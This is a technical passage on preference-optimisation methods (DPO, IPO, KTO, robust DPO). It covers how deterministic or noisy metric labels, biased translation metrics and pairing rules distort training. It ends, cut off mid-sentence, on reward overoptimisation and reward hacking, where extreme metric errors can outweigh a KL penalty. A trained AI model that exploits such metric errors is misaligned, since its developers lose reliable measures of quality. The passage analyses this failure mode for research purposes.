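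### DPO when one output always wins

With random labels, the expected DPO loss for the pair A–B at an implicit margin $m$ is

$$-0.525\log\sigma(m)-0.475\log\sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss is lowest at a margin of $m=0.1$ and rises on either side. It rises at larger margins because they increase the loss when B wins. If A always wins, the loss is just $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.049 at 3 and 0.0009 at 7, and keeps falling as the margin grows.

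A margin of $m$ means training multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{m/\beta}$. With random labels, the best margin of 0.1 multiplies this ratio by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 1.1 if $\beta$ is 1. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference policy, as intended. With deterministic labels, the best margin is infinite, so the best ratio is also infinite, however large $\beta$ is.

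Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and introduced IPO to address it. They show that the KL constraint weakens as preferences become more deterministic. If one output always beats another, DPO's ideal policy gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example, that policy would never produce B, because B scored 0.01 less than A.

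One of their experiments has the same structure as the example. Its dataset has one preference for each pair of three actions, and together these preferences rank the actions strictly. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top action at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularisation was strong. They also found that DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins toward zero, and in best-versus-worst pairing the rejected output never wins for its prompt.

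Standard RLHF has some protection against this that DPO lacks. The RLHF reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularise it. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect when the policy trains on them.

Human datasets with one label per pair can cause the same problem. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish this case from a truly deterministic preference, because more labels per pair would correct the estimate.

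In practice, the margin stays finite. Developers stop training early, often after one pass through the data, and a network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't set each margin separately. If A's lead of 0.01 is noise, outputs resembling B will beat outputs resembling A on other prompts about half the time, and the two kinds of pair will push the shared parameters in opposite directions. Near-ties can therefore restore some of the missing disagreement, as long as the model doesn't memorise individual pairs.

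### IPO turns scores into quantiles

IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability of beating a random competitor. The competitor $y'$ comes from a fixed distribution $\mu$, and the constant $\tau$ plays the role that $\beta$ plays in DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \text{ beats } y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a deterministic metric, the average probability of winning is the output's score quantile. This is the share of $\mu$'s outputs that score lower, with ties counted as half:

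$$F(y)=P\big(s(y')<s(y)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(s(y')=s(y)\big)$$

The objective now has the same form as the RLHF objective, with $F$ as the reward, so its solution has the same form too:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{F(y)/\tau}$$

The exponent $F(y)/\tau$ is the output's log-tilt, the logarithm of the factor that multiplies its reference probability before normalisation. Because $F$ lies between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 1 and $e^{1/\tau}$. The normalising constant $Z$ is at least 1, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. This bound is about 2.7 for $\tau=1$ and about 22,000 for $\tau=0.1$.

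The loss that developers minimise does not mention quantiles. It gives every pair the same target:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(t(y_w)-t(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad t(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The quantiles arise because the pairs overlap. Suppose that $\mu$ gives A, B and C equal probability. The loss sets a target difference of $1/(2\tau)$ for every pair, but these targets conflict because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution is $1/(3\tau)$ for each neighbouring pair and $2/(3\tau)$ for A and C. These equal the differences between the quantiles, $5/6$, $1/2$ and $1/6$, divided by $\tau$.

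The general proof works the same way. Draw two outputs independently from $\mu$. An output $y$ wins with probability $F(y)$ and loses with probability $1-F(y)$, so it contributes $(2F(y)-1)\,t(y)$ on average to the difference $t(y_w)-t(y_l)$. Adding a constant to $t$ changes no difference, so its mean under $\mu$ can be set to zero. Expanding the square then gives, up to a constant,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[t(y)^2-\frac{1}{\tau}\big(2F(y)-1\big)\,t(y)\Big]$$

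Setting the derivative to zero for each output gives $t(y)=(F(y)-\tfrac12)/\tau$, which is the log-tilt minus a constant.

With a uniform reference policy and $\tau=1$, the solution gives A 45%, B 32% and C 23%. IPO has kept B but has not recovered the score gaps. The step in log-probability from B to A equals the step from C to B, although the score gaps are 0.01 and 0.69. A quantile depends on how many sampled outputs score lower, so the step between two outputs depends on how often $\mu$ produces either one or an output that scores between them.

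Changing $\mu$ therefore changes the solution. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under certain conditions, sampling more from the top of the ranking makes IPO separate the top outputs more strongly. The example meets these conditions. If $\mu$ gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, the quantile step from B to A grows from 0.33 to 0.45 and the step from C to B shrinks to 0.275, so the near-tie between A and B now produces the larger step. They also show that when each round of training supplies the samples for the next, the policy can collapse onto a few extreme outputs if sampling is highly on-policy and the updates are too aggressive.

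### Why best-versus-worst pairing breaks the IPO result

The proof requires two outputs drawn independently from the same distribution and ranked only afterwards. Best-versus-worst pairing instead uses the scores to select the pair. The chosen output comes from the top of the distribution and the rejected one from the bottom, so the share of comparisons that an output wins no longer equals its quantile.

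In the example, A–C is the only pair left. IPO's loss is zero whenever A's log-ratio exceeds C's by $1/(2\tau)$, whatever probability B has. With a uniform reference policy and $\tau=1$, a model that gives A, B and C 62%, 0% and 38% has zero loss, and so does one that gives them 0.62%, 99% and 0.38%. The second model gives B almost 3 times its reference probability, which exceeds the bound of 2.7.

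Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-action example in which the data omit one action and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that data almost always contain too few constraints to identify a unique policy. DPO and IPO control the ratio of probabilities within a pair, but not each output's distance from the reference policy. This applies to random pairs too, because no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the texts or recordings a model could produce. The probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalises.

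Suppose instead that a prompt has many best-versus-worst pairs and that no output appears as both chosen and rejected. The loss is zero if every chosen output has a log-ratio $1/(2\tau)$ above every rejected one. Chosen outputs at the 90th and 99th percentiles get the same increase, so even their quantiles are lost.

A result from Pukdee and colleagues shows how strongly the pairing rule can affect the learned reward. If winners and losers come independently from two distributions, with densities $p_+$ and $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Suppose a developer takes the best of $n$ outputs from one batch and the worst of $n$ from a separate batch. For continuous scores, the formula gives

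$$r(y)=(n-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$$

With 16 outputs per batch, an output at the 90th percentile has a reward 33 higher than the median output. With 2 per batch, the difference is 2.2, even though the metric and its scores are the same. The rewards stay finite because the best output of one batch is occasionally worse than the worst output of the other. This never happens when both outputs in a pair come from the same batch, so DPO's ideal margin is again infinite.

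### KTO with a threshold of 0.895

At a threshold of 0.895, KTO treats A as desirable and both B and C as undesirable, although B is almost as good as A. Lowering the threshold to 0.885 makes B desirable. Any change to the metric that preserves the order of the scores keeps the labels the same, as long as the threshold changes with the scores.

At the start of training, every log-ratio and the reference point $z_0$ are zero, so with equal loss weights, KTO pushes A's probability up and B's and C's down with the same strength. The guideline from Ethayarajh and colleagues for imbalanced labels would make the push on A two to three times as strong as the push on B or C. This corrects for the number of labels but still treats B and C equally.

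The strength of the push depends on the slope of the sigmoid:

$$\left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial h_\theta}\right|=\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big),\qquad z=\beta\,(h_\theta-z_0)$$

The product $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is 0.25 at $z=0$, 0.105 at $z=\pm2$ and 0.007 at $z=\pm5$. KTO's gradient therefore becomes small both when the model has already learned an example and when its implied reward strongly contradicts the label. DPO's gradient weight vanishes only in the first case.

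Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an example that the model fits very poorly may have the wrong label. If the model has learned to favour outputs like A and B, KTO may eventually stop lowering B's probability. They also warn that KTO may fail to learn from examples that are difficult but correct. Saturation can take a while to begin. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, reaching $z=2$ requires a log-ratio of 20, or 0.05 per token in a 400-token output.

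The shape of the value function affected accuracy in the KTO experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback. Replacing KTO's value function with $\log\sigma$, which has the shape of DPO's loss, lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing it with a straight line, which never saturates, lowered BIG-Bench Hard accuracy to 6.1%.

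They also trained models by reinforcement learning on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for each chosen output and −1 for each rejected one. This worked as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Neither method uses information about how much better the chosen output is, so the experiment can't show whether models need that information.

### Unbalanced pairs can reverse the order

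The ideal solutions so far assume a model that can represent them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens when the model can't. DPO then finds the closest fit the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. This fit can reverse the true order even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and perfect optimisation.

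Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. The model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^\theta+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^\theta,\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. The labels come from Bradley-Terry choices, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first has the higher reward and wins 73% of the time. This model can raise the probability of the first response relative to the third only by increasing $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second.

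If the data contain only this comparison, the best margin is $\beta\theta=1$, so with $\beta=2$, $\theta$ ends at 0.5. The probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. The best response is now the least likely, even though every label distribution was correct. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

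Deterministic labels would make this worse. If the first response always beats the third, $\theta$ grows without limit and the best response's probability goes to zero. Pairing the best response with the worst would avoid this failure, because it would compare the second response with the third and push $\theta$ down. The risk remains across prompts, though. JoyVoice's rule, for instance, makes many more pairs from some texts than from others, which gives the texts with more pairs more influence on the shared parameters.

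Even a network with billions of parameters can't set the probability of every possible output independently. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't represent. Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback with this method answered 39.3% of questions correctly on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before training. This is consistent with their explanation, although the extra variables could also help in other ways.

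### How trained models rank their own pairs

DPO's ideal solution for deterministic labels gives the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which trained models do this, which they call ranking accuracy. It was below 60% on common preference datasets for most of the preference-tuned chat models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO.

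For Zephyr, ranking accuracy on one validation set was 42%. The calculated accuracy under perfect optimisation of the DPO loss was between 90% and 100%, depending on $\beta$. Length explains part of the shortfall, because chosen outputs tend to be longer and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Correcting for length raised accuracy to 54%, which is still close to chance.

The models also misranked pairs from their own training data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

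The reason is that DPO measures progress from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected output a log-probability $c$ higher than the chosen one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss has fallen to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13. With $c=50$, it must fall to 0.007.

The gradient also shrinks before training corrects the order. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected output's log-probability starts 3 higher than the chosen one's. By the time training reduces this lead to 1, the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, but the rejected output is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. They found that even a reference model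 already trained on preferences misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

Their remedy ignores the reference policy's ranking wherever it is wrong, so the gradient stays large until the model has the right order. This improved results on two chat benchmarks by an average of 41% relative to DPO. In related theoretical work, *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that, for the kinds of functions neural networks represent, lowering DPO-type losses does not guarantee fewer ranking errors unless the loss also enforces a minimum margin.

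Low ranking accuracy is not always a fault. Suppose the reference policy makes B $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as A. If labels are sampled at random and A wins 52.5% of the time, DPO's ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies A's relative probability by 2.7, and B remains more likely. That is sensible for a score gap of 0.01, but it is an error under ranking accuracy, just as making C more likely than A would be.

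Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with win rate early in training, but later it kept rising while win rate fell. Zhang and Ranganath object that ranking accuracy is calculated on a fixed set of outputs, some of which the model might almost never generate. A higher ranking accuracy can therefore mean that a model fits its labels better while its own outputs get worse.

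## How metric errors enter the training labels

When a metric scores output A at 0.90 and output B at 0.89, B may still be better. If so, the pair is a label flip, and DPO trains the model toward the worse output. Even when the order is right, part of the score gap may be metric error.

A score is an output's true quality plus an error, which can be random or systematic. Random error has no pattern across outputs, as when a speech recogniser gets one word wrong in one recording for a reason that doesn't apply to others. Systematic error follows a property that many outputs share. A recogniser may do worse on one accent, or a translation metric may score long sentences too high. Running a deterministic metric again reveals neither kind of error, because it returns the same score each time.

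### How often random errors flip a pair

Suppose one output is better than another by $d$, and the metric adds an independent error to each score. The errors, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $e$. The score gap is then

$$s_1-s_2=d+\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$$

The variances of the two errors add up to $2e^2$, so the score gap has mean $d$ and standard deviation $e\sqrt2$. The label flips when the score gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

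$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{e\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$. With $e=1$, the label flips 36% of the time if the true gap is 0.5 and 8% if it is 2. Flips are most common in near-ties, where a wrong label does the least harm.

A developer can see the gap in scores but not the gap in quality. If quality also varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, the quality gap averages half the score gap, and a pair with score gap $g$ is mislabeled with probability $\Phi(-g/2)$, which is 40% for a score gap of 0.5 and 16% for a score gap of 2. A minimum score gap, like the 0.05 that Vajda and colleagues used for translations, therefore removes the pairs most likely to be mislabeled.

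### What selecting the best and worst of 16 does

Pairing the best and worst of many candidates is a stronger filter. Suppose a pipeline samples 16 outputs whose quality and metric error both follow a standard normal distribution, independently of each other. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, so the highest score averages $1.77\times\sqrt2$, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average:

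| | Expected score | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 16 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Lowest of 16 | −2.50 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Gap | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Only about 1.3% of the labels are wrong with best-versus-worst pairing, compared with 25% if the pipeline paired candidates at random. But half of the average score gap is still error, because the top candidate ranked first partly because it was good and partly because the metric overrated it.

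If quality has standard deviation $q$, the share of the gap that reflects quality is

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+e^2}$$

Quality's share of the gap is the same for any number of candidates, so sampling more candidates increases both the quality and the error in the chosen output. The share falls when the candidates are similar. With $q=0.5$ and $e=1$, error makes up 80% of the gap.

### When the model can learn the error

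Suppose the metric's whole error comes from length, and length is unrelated to quality. The chosen output is then on average 2.5 standard deviations longer than the rejected one, and it is longer in about 98.7% of pairs, exactly as often as it is better. DPO cannot distinguish these two patterns, so a model can lower its loss by writing better outputs, longer ones or both. The same applies to smoothness in speech, or to any other feature the network can detect and the metric overrates.

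Random error gives the model much less to learn. It may favour a recording with a pause in one pair and a recording without one in the next, so its effects largely cancel. In 10,000 pairs, the average difference in a feature unrelated to the scores would typically be only 0.014 standard deviations. A model can still memorise such errors if it trains for long on a few pairs.

Real metrics have both systematic and random error. When outputs are selected by score, quality and each kind of error contribute to the score gap in proportion to their variance. If a quarter of the error variance is systematic, the gap of 5.0 consists of 2.5 from quality, about 0.6 from systematic error and 1.9 from random error. If the model learns only what recurs across pairs, a fifth of what it learns is the metric's bias.

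A bias also changes the flip formula. If the metric overrates the worse output by $b$ on average, relative to the better one, the probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d-b}{e\sqrt2}\right)$$

With $d=0.5$, $b=1$ and $e=1$, 64% of the labels are wrong. Halving the random error raises this to 76%, because random error then cancels the bias less often. Averaging several metrics that share a bias can therefore make the labels worse, since it reduces the random error but not the bias.

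### Systematic errors in translation metrics

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a bias of this kind in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*. They had people rate 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts from 0 to 3 and compared the ratings with scores from automatic metrics. In one post, the writer asks what something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. A literal translation, in which the writer asks how many metres the other person bought, scored 0.88 on XCOMET, a later relative of COMET.

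Translations without errors averaged 0.568 on XCOMET, while translations with severe errors averaged 0.743. Human ratings fell from 2.33 to 0.29 between the same two groups. Qiu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to literal translation, which stays close to the source text but often misses the meaning of slang. Translations that people rated 0 or 1 but XCOMET scored above 0.7 made up 29% of the sample. The dataset has equal numbers of translations at each rating, so this is more than half of the translations with those ratings.

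These averages compare translations of different posts, whereas a preference pair compares two translations of the same post. Posts full of slang may produce both high scores and severe errors, so the averages do not show how often the worse translation in a pair is scored higher. But if a pair contains a literal and an idiomatic translation, XCOMET's bias would favour the literal one.

In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe another bias, toward fluent translations that leave out or invent part of the content. They compared XCOMET and a similar metric with a language model's estimate of how much of the source's meaning each translation preserved. The metrics were reliable for translations that kept nearly all or almost none of the meaning, but they often gave high scores to flawed translations that kept between 30% and 80% of it.

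Best-versus-worst pairing mostly skips these middling translations. This avoids some wrong labels, but it also gives the model few examples of a fluent translation losing to a complete one.

*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that a translation model learned to write significantly longer translations from the preference labels in an earlier dataset. Those labels came from two metrics, which ranked translations written by people, GPT-4 and a smaller model. The chosen translations were longer on average than the rejected ones, and 45% of the chosen ones came from GPT-4. It is unclear whether the model's longer translations were an error, because people may also have preferred some of the longer translations in the dataset.

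### How often people disagree with the metric

Agrawal and colleagues compared several metrics with human ratings to choose one for their dataset, MT-Pref. Five systems translated each of 200 English sentences into German and each of 200 Chinese sentences into English. One professional linguist per language pair rated all five translations of each sentence from 0 to 100, with ties allowed.

The metric they chose averages two versions of XCOMET. The translation it scored highest was among those the linguist judged best for 47.0% of the English-German sentences and 48.7% of the Chinese-English ones. A version of COMET that also sees a human reference translation did slightly better for English-German, at 50.5%, and slightly worse for Chinese-English, at 47.1%.

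Based on the linguists' counts, picking a system at random would have succeeded about 26% of the time for English-German and 39% for Chinese-English. These rates are higher than one in five because translations could tie for best. For Chinese-English, always picking Google Translate would have succeeded about 57% of the time, more often than the metric did.

The metric can fail to identify the best of five translations and still rank a good one above a bad one. MT-Pref pairs the highest-scoring translation with the lowest-scoring, so these figures do not mean that half of its labels are wrong. One older system, NLLB-54B, produced about 46% of the rejected translations, so many pairs probably have a clear winner. The model could also learn from these pairs what NLLB-54B's translations look like.

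The correlations give a rough idea of how much of the gap is error. In the normal model above, the share of the gap that reflects quality equals the squared correlation between score and quality. The chosen metric's correlation with the linguist's ratings was 0.34 for English-German and 0.43 for Chinese-English, which gives shares of about 12% and 19%. The true shares are probably higher, because inconsistency in the ratings lowers the correlation.

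A more direct test is to have people score the finished pairs. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate sentences with or without the surrounding text. They ranked its translations by COMET and kept pairs whose scores differed by 0.2 to 10 points. Annotators scored 200 of the English-Spanish pairs without knowing which translation had the higher COMET score.

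The annotators preferred the chosen translation in 112 pairs and the rejected one in 66, and tied the other 22. The average scores were 74.97 for the chosen translations and 72.79 for the rejected ones. The metric was clearly better than chance, but the annotators disagreed with its label in 37% of the pairs where they had a preference. This is close to the 36% that the flip formula gives when the true gap is half the metric's typical error. The model produced only two translations for each type of input, so these pairs were much less selected than pairs made from the best and worst of 16.

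The 37% includes the annotators' mistakes. If they were wrong in 20% of the pairs, independently of the metric, the metric's labels would be wrong in about 28%. If the 66 reversed pairs have an error in common, a model can learn it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not rule out a bias from the metric.

Human preference data is noisy too. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collect published estimates of how often labels disagree with a more trusted judgement. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, crowd workers disagreed 19–37% of the time and language models acting as judges 15–34%. Reward models disagreed on 21–27% of pairs in a summarisation dataset.

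Automatic judges also disagree with one another. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback. A pipeline that replaces crowd workers with a metric may therefore have no more wrong labels than before. But a single metric applies the same biases to every pair, while the biases of many annotators partly cancel out.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

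Several losses try to correct for wrong labels. The simplest assume that every label has the same probability $\rho$ of being wrong. Write $m$ for a pair's implicit margin and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for its DPO loss. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(m)+\rho\,\ell(-m)$$

This loss has its minimum at

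$$m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The best margin is 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$ and 0.4 for $\rho=0.4$. Smoothing therefore avoids the infinite best margin that deterministic labels cause under plain DPO. But it gives every pair the same target, whether the score gap was 0.01 or 0.70.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing changes what the loss estimates. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

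$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(m)-\rho\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\rho}$$

Suppose $m$ is the margin of the truly better output over the worse one. With probability $1-\rho$ the label is right, and the numerator is as above. With probability $\rho$ the label is wrong, and the two losses swap places. The average numerator is

$$(1-\rho)\big[(1-\rho)\ell(m)-\rho\,\ell(-m)\big]+\rho\big[(1-\rho)\ell(-m)-\rho\,\ell(m)\big]$$

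The terms with $\ell(-m)$ cancel, which leaves $(1-2\rho)\,\ell(m)$. Dividing by $1-2\rho$ gives exactly the DPO loss for the correct label.

Robust DPO increases variance. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, it needs roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many for $\rho=0.1$ and 25 times for $\rho=0.4$.

The two corrections change DPO's gradient weight in opposite directions. DPO increases a pair's margin $m$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Smoothing subtracts $\rho$ from this weight, so the gradient starts to reduce the margin once it is large enough. Robust DPO adds $\rho/(1-2\rho)$, so the weight always stays above that amount. For a pair with only one label, the robust DPO loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, so the method relies on many similar pairs, some with wrong labels, to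 pull the model in opposite directions.

Both losses also need a value for $\rho$, but a single value fits metric errors poorly. In the first example above, random errors alone gave flip rates of 36% and 8% for different true gaps. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content and how the two responses relate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that KTO implicitly ignores noisy data because its gradient is small for examples that strongly contradict the model. They claim the same for preference cycles, but a single metric cannot produce cycles because its scores put all outputs in one order. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to help KTO learn correct but difficult examples. However, with a lower $\beta$, an example must contradict the model more strongly before its gradient becomes small, which weakens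 the protection against wrong labels.

### Experiments that add wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler deliberately added wrong labels to measure their effect. They trained a small language model with DPO on summarisation and on dialogue, and used a much larger reward model as the true measure of quality. They sampled eight outputs per prompt and paired them at random. One kind of noise flipped labels at random, and another drew them from Bradley-Terry probabilities. A third added an independent normal error to each score before ranking, as in the flip formula.

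All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same flip rate. Below 30%, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. These results are reassuring about random metric errors, particularly after best-versus-worst pairing has removed most flips. But none of the three kinds favours a recognisable feature, so the experiment does not test systematic error.

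Gao, Alon and Metzler found that keeping only pairs with large quality gaps improved results when the noise came from normally distributed errors or Bradley-Terry probabilities, even though the most effective filters removed over half the data. Filtering did not help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because those flips are just as common in pairs with large gaps. They measured the gaps with the same reward model that defined true quality, whereas a real pipeline has to filter by the metric's own score gap, which includes the metric's error.

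Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference policy did not help, and sometimes made results worse. Consistent with this, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that a smaller $\beta$ makes DPO more stable when individual outputs are of low quality, but that DPO remains vulnerable to flipped pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss, robust DPO, on film reviews labelled by a sentiment classifier. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave the corrected losses the true flip rate. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The same classifier made the clean labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that robust DPO recovered from the added flips but cannot reveal the classifier's own errors.

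Robust DPO recovered less in a later test with a chat model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. They also tested two methods that correct individual pairs. Their own method gives each label a reliability weight, which stays at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. *PLC-DPO* uses the model's margin to estimate whether a label is correct or reversed, or the pair is a tie.

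The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as it had on the film reviews. It weakens the training signal from correct labels as well as wrong ones. Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even when given the true flip rate.

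The last two methods beat DPO even without added flips. UltraFeedback may already contain wrong labels that they correct, or they may help for another reason. Luo and colleagues found that *PLC-DPO*'s corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. In its own evaluation with 20% flips, *PLC-DPO* gave flipped pairs an average flip probability of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the other pairs. Luo and colleagues measured only the final model, which may explain part of the difference. With reliability weights, 26% to 51% of the correction fell on flipped pairs, which is 1.7 to 2.6 times chance.

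Any method is also limited in what it can infer from one label. Luo and colleagues prove that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward difference of $d$, and right and wrong labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best test misclassifies a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a difference of 1.

### Why corrections for random flips leave a shared bias

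Suppose a metric overrates length, so that a long, worse output beats a short, better one 60% of the time. Robust DPO treats label errors as random flips that occur with the same probability $\rho$ for every pair. To undo them, it multiplies each win rate's distance from 50% by $1/(1-2\rho)$. With $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 2.5, so the long output's win rate rises from 60% to 75%, which strengthens the bias. Label smoothing moves the win rate toward 50%, which weakens the bias but still leaves the worse output ahead.

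Luo and colleagues show the same problem in simulations where the true preference is a weighted sum of features. In one set, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, so they pulled the learned weights in the wrong direction. The average error in the weights' direction was 0.591 with DPO and 0.592 with robust DPO. Robust DPO lowered the total error from 0.666 to 0.556, but only by correcting the size of the weights. Reliability weights reduced the error in direction slightly, to 0.566, while training on the correct labels reduced it to 0.153.

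Methods that correct individual pairs have trouble with bias because they use the model to identify wrong labels. If the model has already learned to favour length, they may keep wrong labels that favour longer outputs and reverse correct labels that favour shorter ones. Luo and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the first DPO fit points in the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that label flips tied to a feature can prevent this. KTO has the same weakness because it ignores labels that contradict the model, and biased labels no longer do so once the model has learned the bias.

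Estimating flip probabilities from the content of each pair can solve this only with outside information. If long outputs usually win, a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether length improves quality or the metric scores long outputs too highly. The developer needs other evidence, such as human judgements of pairs where the better output is shorter, or a second measure with different errors.

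Wang and colleagues use a second measure to correct the scores before ranking. A language model judges how fully a translation matches the source, and the pipeline multiplies the metric's score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 based on that judgment. If a fluent translation scores 90 but matches the source poorly, a multiplier of 0.3 lowers its score to 27, below a complete translation that keeps its score of 60. This can reverse a biased label, as long as the language model does not make the same mistake as the metric.

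## Whether ranking reduces overoptimization

Because a metric has errors, training on it past a certain point leads to overoptimization. This might happen later with rankings than with scores, or it might happen just as soon without the developer noticing.

### The case for ranking

Ranks limit the influence of any single score. Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for a prompt, and the metric gives seven of them scores between 0 and 1 and mistakenly gives the eighth a score of 100. The group's mean is then about 13, so training lowers the probability of all seven ordinary outputs, including the good ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that one large error can reverse the updates for other outputs in this way. If evenly spaced ranks replace the scores, the wrongly scored output still comes first, but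 the three best ordinary outputs are now above the mean too. The wrongly scored output also moves closer to the mean, from 2.6 standard deviations above it to 1.5.

Extreme scores can also defeat the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one output in a million scores above 1,000 and the average score is zero. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence is only

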